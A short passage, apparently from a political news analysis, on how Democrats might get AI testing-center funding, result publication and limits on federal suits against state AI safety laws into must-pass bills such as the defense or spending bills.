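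Democrats' best chance of getting Trump's signature may be to attach AI provisions to a bill he needs, such as the annual defense bill or a spending bill. They could write the testing center into law, guarantee its budget, require it to publish unclassified results, or bar the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against state safety laws. Budd's letter suggests that the publication requirement could attract some Republican support. A ban on the lawsuits would be harder to win, because it would undo a policy that Trump adopted after Congress refused to pass it.
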